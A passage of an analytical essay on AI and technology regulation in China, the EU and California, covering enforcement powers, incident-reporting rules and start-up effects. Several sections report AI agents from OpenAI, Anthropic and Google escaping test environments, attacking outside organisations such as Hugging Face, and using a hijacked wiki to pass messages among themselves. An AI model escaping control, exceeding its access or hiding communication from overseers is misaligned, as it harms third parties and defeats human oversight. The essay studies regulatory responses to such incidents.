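Chinese technology companies lost more than $800 billion of market value in the six months after their peak in February 2021, according to Zhang. Measuring from a peak exaggerates the loss, and share prices had other reasons to fall, including the threat that Washington would remove Chinese companies from US exchanges. But US technology shares rose that year, so a worldwide fall in technology shares can't explain the loss. Investors were nervous about officials. When the head of the delivery company Meituan posted an ancient poem about an emperor who suppressed dissent, the company lost $26 billion of value in two days.

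*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, has the best evidence on start-ups. They compared 41 industries closely connected to the big platforms with 127 that were not, before and after China issued antitrust guidelines for platforms in February 2021. After the guidelines, the number of investments a month in the connected industries fell by 22.66% relative to the other industries, and the number of new companies fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding, and Rong and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about what regulators would allow.

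These figures are relative. If investment rose by 1% in the connected industries and by 30% elsewhere, investment in the connected industries would end up about 22% lower than if it had kept pace. This helps reconcile the study with the record $131 billion that Chinese technology start-ups raised in 2021, according to eMarketer's *China’s tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021*. A Leiden University lecturer, writing for Stanford's DigiChina, objects to the term "tech crackdown" because officials barely touched robotics, semiconductors or biotechnology.

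The comparison may also overstate the total loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a delivery app to a robot maker, the gap between the two groups grows by $20 million, although total investment is unchanged. Zhang thinks the crackdown steered investors towards such "hard" technology. The study also can't separate the effect of summonses from that of the published guidelines and fines. Published law can deter investors too. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024) found that China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016 substantially reduced venture investment.

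Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion in 2024 by September, more than 82% below the 2021 peak, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). At the same pace, the full-year total would still have been about 75% below the peak. By then, a property slump, Covid lockdowns and US limits on investment in China had also discouraged investors. The crackdown probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it caused.

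### Pressure on AI companies

The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. In the first phase it took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source datasets, according to *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the second phase had removed 5.6 million more items by September. The official targets included faked disaster scenes, impersonation and content harmful to children, all of which many governments try to stop.

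Much of this work was private, according to a CAC statement reprinted in 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Officials in Zhejiang province advised major platforms one company at a time, and officials in Guangdong told several apps individually what to correct. Companies that refused faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The statement doesn't describe what the officials asked for, so other companies could learn only that the meetings had taken place.

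The government has announced some of its other steps, while others are known only from press reports:

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Officials advise leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States | Press report |
| July 31, 2025 | The CAC summons Nvidia, the US chip company | Official announcement |
| August 2025 | Officials urge Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips | Press report |
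| September 2025 | The CAC tells large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip | Press report |
| April 2026 | The state planning agency orders Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus | Official order |
| June 2026 | New rules tighten control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology | Published rules |
| June and July 2026 | Officials discuss limiting foreign access to China's best AI models | Press report |

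The CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks after Washington had let it resume selling the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator asked the company to explain "backdoor safety risks". Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. The worry had some basis, because US lawmakers had proposed putting tracking technology in exported chips (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). But the CAC published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the reported advice against buying it also helped Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. US export limits contributed to the fall.

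The reports about staff are less detailed. The Wall Street Journal reported the 2025 travel advice. The host of *The Platform State*, a 2026 episode of the Sinica podcast, mentions bans on leading AI researchers leaving China but doesn't say how many people they affect. Advice against visiting one country is also much milder than a ban on leaving China.

Three unnamed people told Reuters about the 2026 talks on foreign access to Chinese AI models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, AsiaOne, 2026). The commerce ministry led the meetings, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (the maker of GLM-5.2) attended. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national-security offences. Two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models. The talks began at about the time of the US export order on Anthropic's models, and two sources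 said Chinese officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against China.

### Has uncertainty held Chinese AI back?

Chinese chatbots censor themselves. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025, refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The law clearly encourages such refusals, so they are stronger evidence that companies obey the law than that they go beyond it.

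AI companions are a better test. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on services that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to a University of Cologne blog. The rules forbid encouraging "unhealthy" dependence, which is hard to measure. Before the rules took effect in July, ByteDance and Alibaba told users they would close features for creating AI companions, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Closing a whole feature looks like overcompliance, though ByteDance directed its users to a separate companion app and so may only have moved the riskier service away from its main chatbot. Character.AI had made a similar retreat in the United States.

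The uncertainty does not appear to have stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. In July 2026, Reuters described GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. This is good evidence that vague rules and sudden intervention don't always cripple innovation. It doesn't show that they are harmless, because nobody knows what the same companies would have built with clearer rules and more foreign chips.

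The Chinese government has also treated AI unusually favourably. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the 2023 measures do little to protect the public and mainly signal to companies and investors that the government supports the industry. An AI founder could therefore worry less about a sudden crackdown than the founder of a shopping or tutoring app. The state can also influence a favoured company more quietly, for example as a shareholder. According to the podcast's notes, a national AI fund holds a small voting stake in DeepSeek.

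Zhang warns in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that lax treatment of AI now could lead to a crisis later. The 2026 campaign mostly punished individual accounts and small apps, so it doesn't yet amount to the crackdown she describes. The order to undo the Manus sale is more worrying for founders, because the $2 billion deal had already closed.

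## Broad duties written into law in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is as vague in places as China's rules on generative AI. Officials in Brussels also have to choose which companies to pursue. But the Act names the authority in charge, requires it to give reasons for many of its decisions, and lets a company challenge those decisions in court.

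### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules for AI developers cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the main provision, lists what the developer must do:

- test the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
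- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from the model's development, release or use;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- give the model and the hardware it runs on "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health, public security or "the society as a whole". These terms set a broad standard, since legislators in 2024 could hardly have listed the right tests for a model released in 2026.

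Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, objects that the Act hands companies and the European Commission, the EU's executive, political choices that EU law reserves for the legislature. If a company decides what counts as harm to society and only the Commission checks its answer, no elected legislator has made the decision. The objection is serious for harms like political manipulation, because people disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. It matters less for a model that breaks into other companies' computers, because nobody defends that.

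### What the code of practice adds

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that makes the duties more specific. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that signs must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test each model against that limit, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the results. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

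Companies don't have to sign the code. A signatory can use it to show compliance with the Act, while a company that refuses must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission has said that non-signatories may get more requests for information. When it sets a fine, it must also take into account a company's commitments under the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

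This is a little like the "voluntary" requests from the White House, because refusing has consequences. But companies can read in advance what they would be signing and what happens if they don't sign. Meta openly refused and continued doing business in Europe.

The code still has gaps. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, so it is unclear which reporting deadline applied. OpenAI eventually filed a report. The Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met even the Act's loose requirement.

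### The Commission's powers

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it ask for a model's source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also mentions the model's weights, and lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

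The Commission can also "request" that a company fix a violation, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The word is misleading, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Article 93* leaves officials a lot of discretion. They can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawing a model altogether is much harsher, yet the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal, but the article's text doesn't require it.

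The AI Office also cannot pursue everyone. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### The agents that escaped

The first real test of these powers came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and, in a similar incident, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

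On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisation based in the EU.

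The companies' best defence is probably that the Act doesn't apply. The text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither company intended its model to leave the test environment or attack anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before their release.

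The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The best support for this reading is the duty to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", since most development happens before release. If the exclusion covered all development before release, that word would add very little to the duty. But the word might cover only models that the company later releases, in which case the duty would not apply to a model it never releases.

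The Commission could also argue that at least one of the models in the OpenAI case was already on the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the agents ran on two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI put Sol on general release on July 9. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role", as quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only in-house. If so, it could cover the research model too, though the Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use is limited to use "in the Union", and OpenAI does most of its research in California.

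In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future attacks. Herbosch sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so he has no obvious reason to play down its powers. OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack but did not report a May incident in which its models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission considers that OpenAI should have reported that incident too.

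Google also disclosed in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a test, but the reported investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may not have finished with the Google case, which it learned about later. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also said that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. If the Commission fines OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google for the same conduct, it will need to explain why.

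Formal investigations might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit thought regulators should specify which precautions they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has solved a safety problem.

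### What a company can do about a decision

If the Commission goes ahead, OpenAI and Anthropic will have more ways to defend themselves than either had in its dealings with the Commerce Department:

1. A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
2. The company may get a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office and can offer commitments there. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.
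3. Before the Commission restricts or recalls a model, the company normally has at least ten working days to respond, under a procedure borrowed from EU product law.
4. Before a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus evidence.
5. The company can then see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the rest in confidence.
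6. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. Investigating restarts the clock, but only up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.
7. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or reduce the fine. It can also increase it, which gives a company with a weak case some reason not to appeal.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, not just fines. A company usually has two months to sue, but suing doesn't suspend the decision. A model the Commission has withdrawn therefore stays off the market unless a judge orders otherwise, and a full case can take years.

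The Commission can act much faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It could have used this power on a Friday night much as Lutnick used his letter, but unlike him it would have needed initial evidence that the company had broken the AI Act. The Commission wrote the interim-measures clause itself, in a regulation that was supposed to contain "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A company could plausibly argue that a power to stop a product is neither, and that only the legislature could grant it.

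### California's narrower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A developer that exceeds the law's thresholds for both computing and revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

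| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The European Commission | The state attorney general |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Reporting an incident | "Without undue delay", with deadlines in the code | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
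| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes | No |

SB 53 defines a reportable incident quite precisely. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies can therefore usually tell whether they have to report something, but the definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that none of the transparency laws passed in the US so far would have covered such events. The EU's broader wording may cover them, but its meaning is open to dispute.

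The main public accusation under SB 53 is that a company failed to follow its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with a high hacking risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

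SB 53 makes developers keep their own promises but lets them set their own limits. It is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise, so a careful company that makes strict commitments takes on more legal risk than a careless one that makes few. The ban on misleading statements helps only if a company has said something specific enough to be false.

Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 yet. He sued OpenAI in November under older laws with larger potential penalties. A $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue for OpenAI, which takes in $20 billion a year. Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its conduct. OpenAI first published such a framework before any law required it, so SB 53 contributed more by making the promise enforceable than by prompting the disclosure.

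### Do statutes date quickly and burden small firms?

Critics say a statute about AI will be out of date before officials can enforce it, and the EU has given them some evidence. In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act came into force, legislators amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant to simplify the law. Among other things, it postponed duties for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring software. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes its rules less stable.

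Companies that had prepared for the original dates had reason to complain, but the EU made the change publicly and for every company, unlike the SEC when it reversed its position on cryptocurrency. The parts of the Act most likely to become outdated are easier to change than the rest. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months, and experts can revise the code without amending the Act. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. The EU's research exemption is harder to change because it is in the Act itself, and legislators probably did not imagine in 2024 that a model could attack another company during a test.

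The fines support the complaint about small firms more than the duties do. Few small companies can afford to train a model above either law's threshold, and SB 53's revenue threshold exempts them from its heaviest duties. But the EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual turnover. Elsewhere in the Act, small companies face the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, but this protection does not cover fines on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission must still keep every fine proportionate.

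University researchers may also have to spend time finding out whether the law covers them. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that research outside the Act's exceptions, even research done in the United States, must comply with the whole Act. The paper mentions fines of up to €35 million, but that maximum is for practices the Act bans, so an ordinary research project is unlikely to face it.

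It is too early to measure the economic cost of either law. The closest evidence comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or mishandled people's data. The privacy law also applies to almost every business that handles personal information, while the systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of AI developers. The study is therefore better evidence of the danger of rules that apply to everyone than of the cost of SB 53.

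The benefits are just as uncertain. The EU's reporting duty may have been why OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the company also announced the attack publicly, which no American law required. The duty did not make it report the RubyGems incident. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, considers information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, thinks the AI Office has adequate powers but lacks staff and political backing.

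If OpenAI challenges a fine, the court will probably have to decide what the research exemption means. The Commission could avoid a ruling, as the Commerce Department did over its June letter, by accepting commitments from OpenAI and closing the case. But those commitments would at least take the form of a legal decision.

### The federal order against state AI laws

In the United States, the federal government has also used threats to discourage states from passing or keeping AI statutes. Two attempts to stop the states through Congress failed in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put a similar provision into a defence bill failed later that year. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to get much of the same result without Congress.

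The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered "onerous". States with laws on the list could lose part of their funding from a $42 billion rural broadband programme. The order also asked two federal regulators to consider national standards that might override state law, and told White House staff to draft a bill for Congress.

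The administration reasonably argued that a developer selling one model nationwide may have to comply with 50 different state laws, and that the strictest state would in practice set the policy for everyone. Compliance would be harder for a small company than for Google. The Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate business beyond its borders.

But an executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress, a federal agency acting within its powers, or a court applying federal law can. The threat to withhold broadband money was legally doubtful, because Congress has to state the conditions on federal grants clearly, and it had not made AI policy one of them. Even so, a governor who cares only moderately about an AI bill might drop it to avoid waiting years for a court to restore the money.

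New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. The act requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul had first negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. This reduced the conflict between state laws that the administration complained about, though the AI industry had also lobbied for changes. California's law took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

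Colorado did retreat from its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that the order criticised by name. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in 2027. The threat probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The governor had asked for changes on the day he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once when Trump issued his order.
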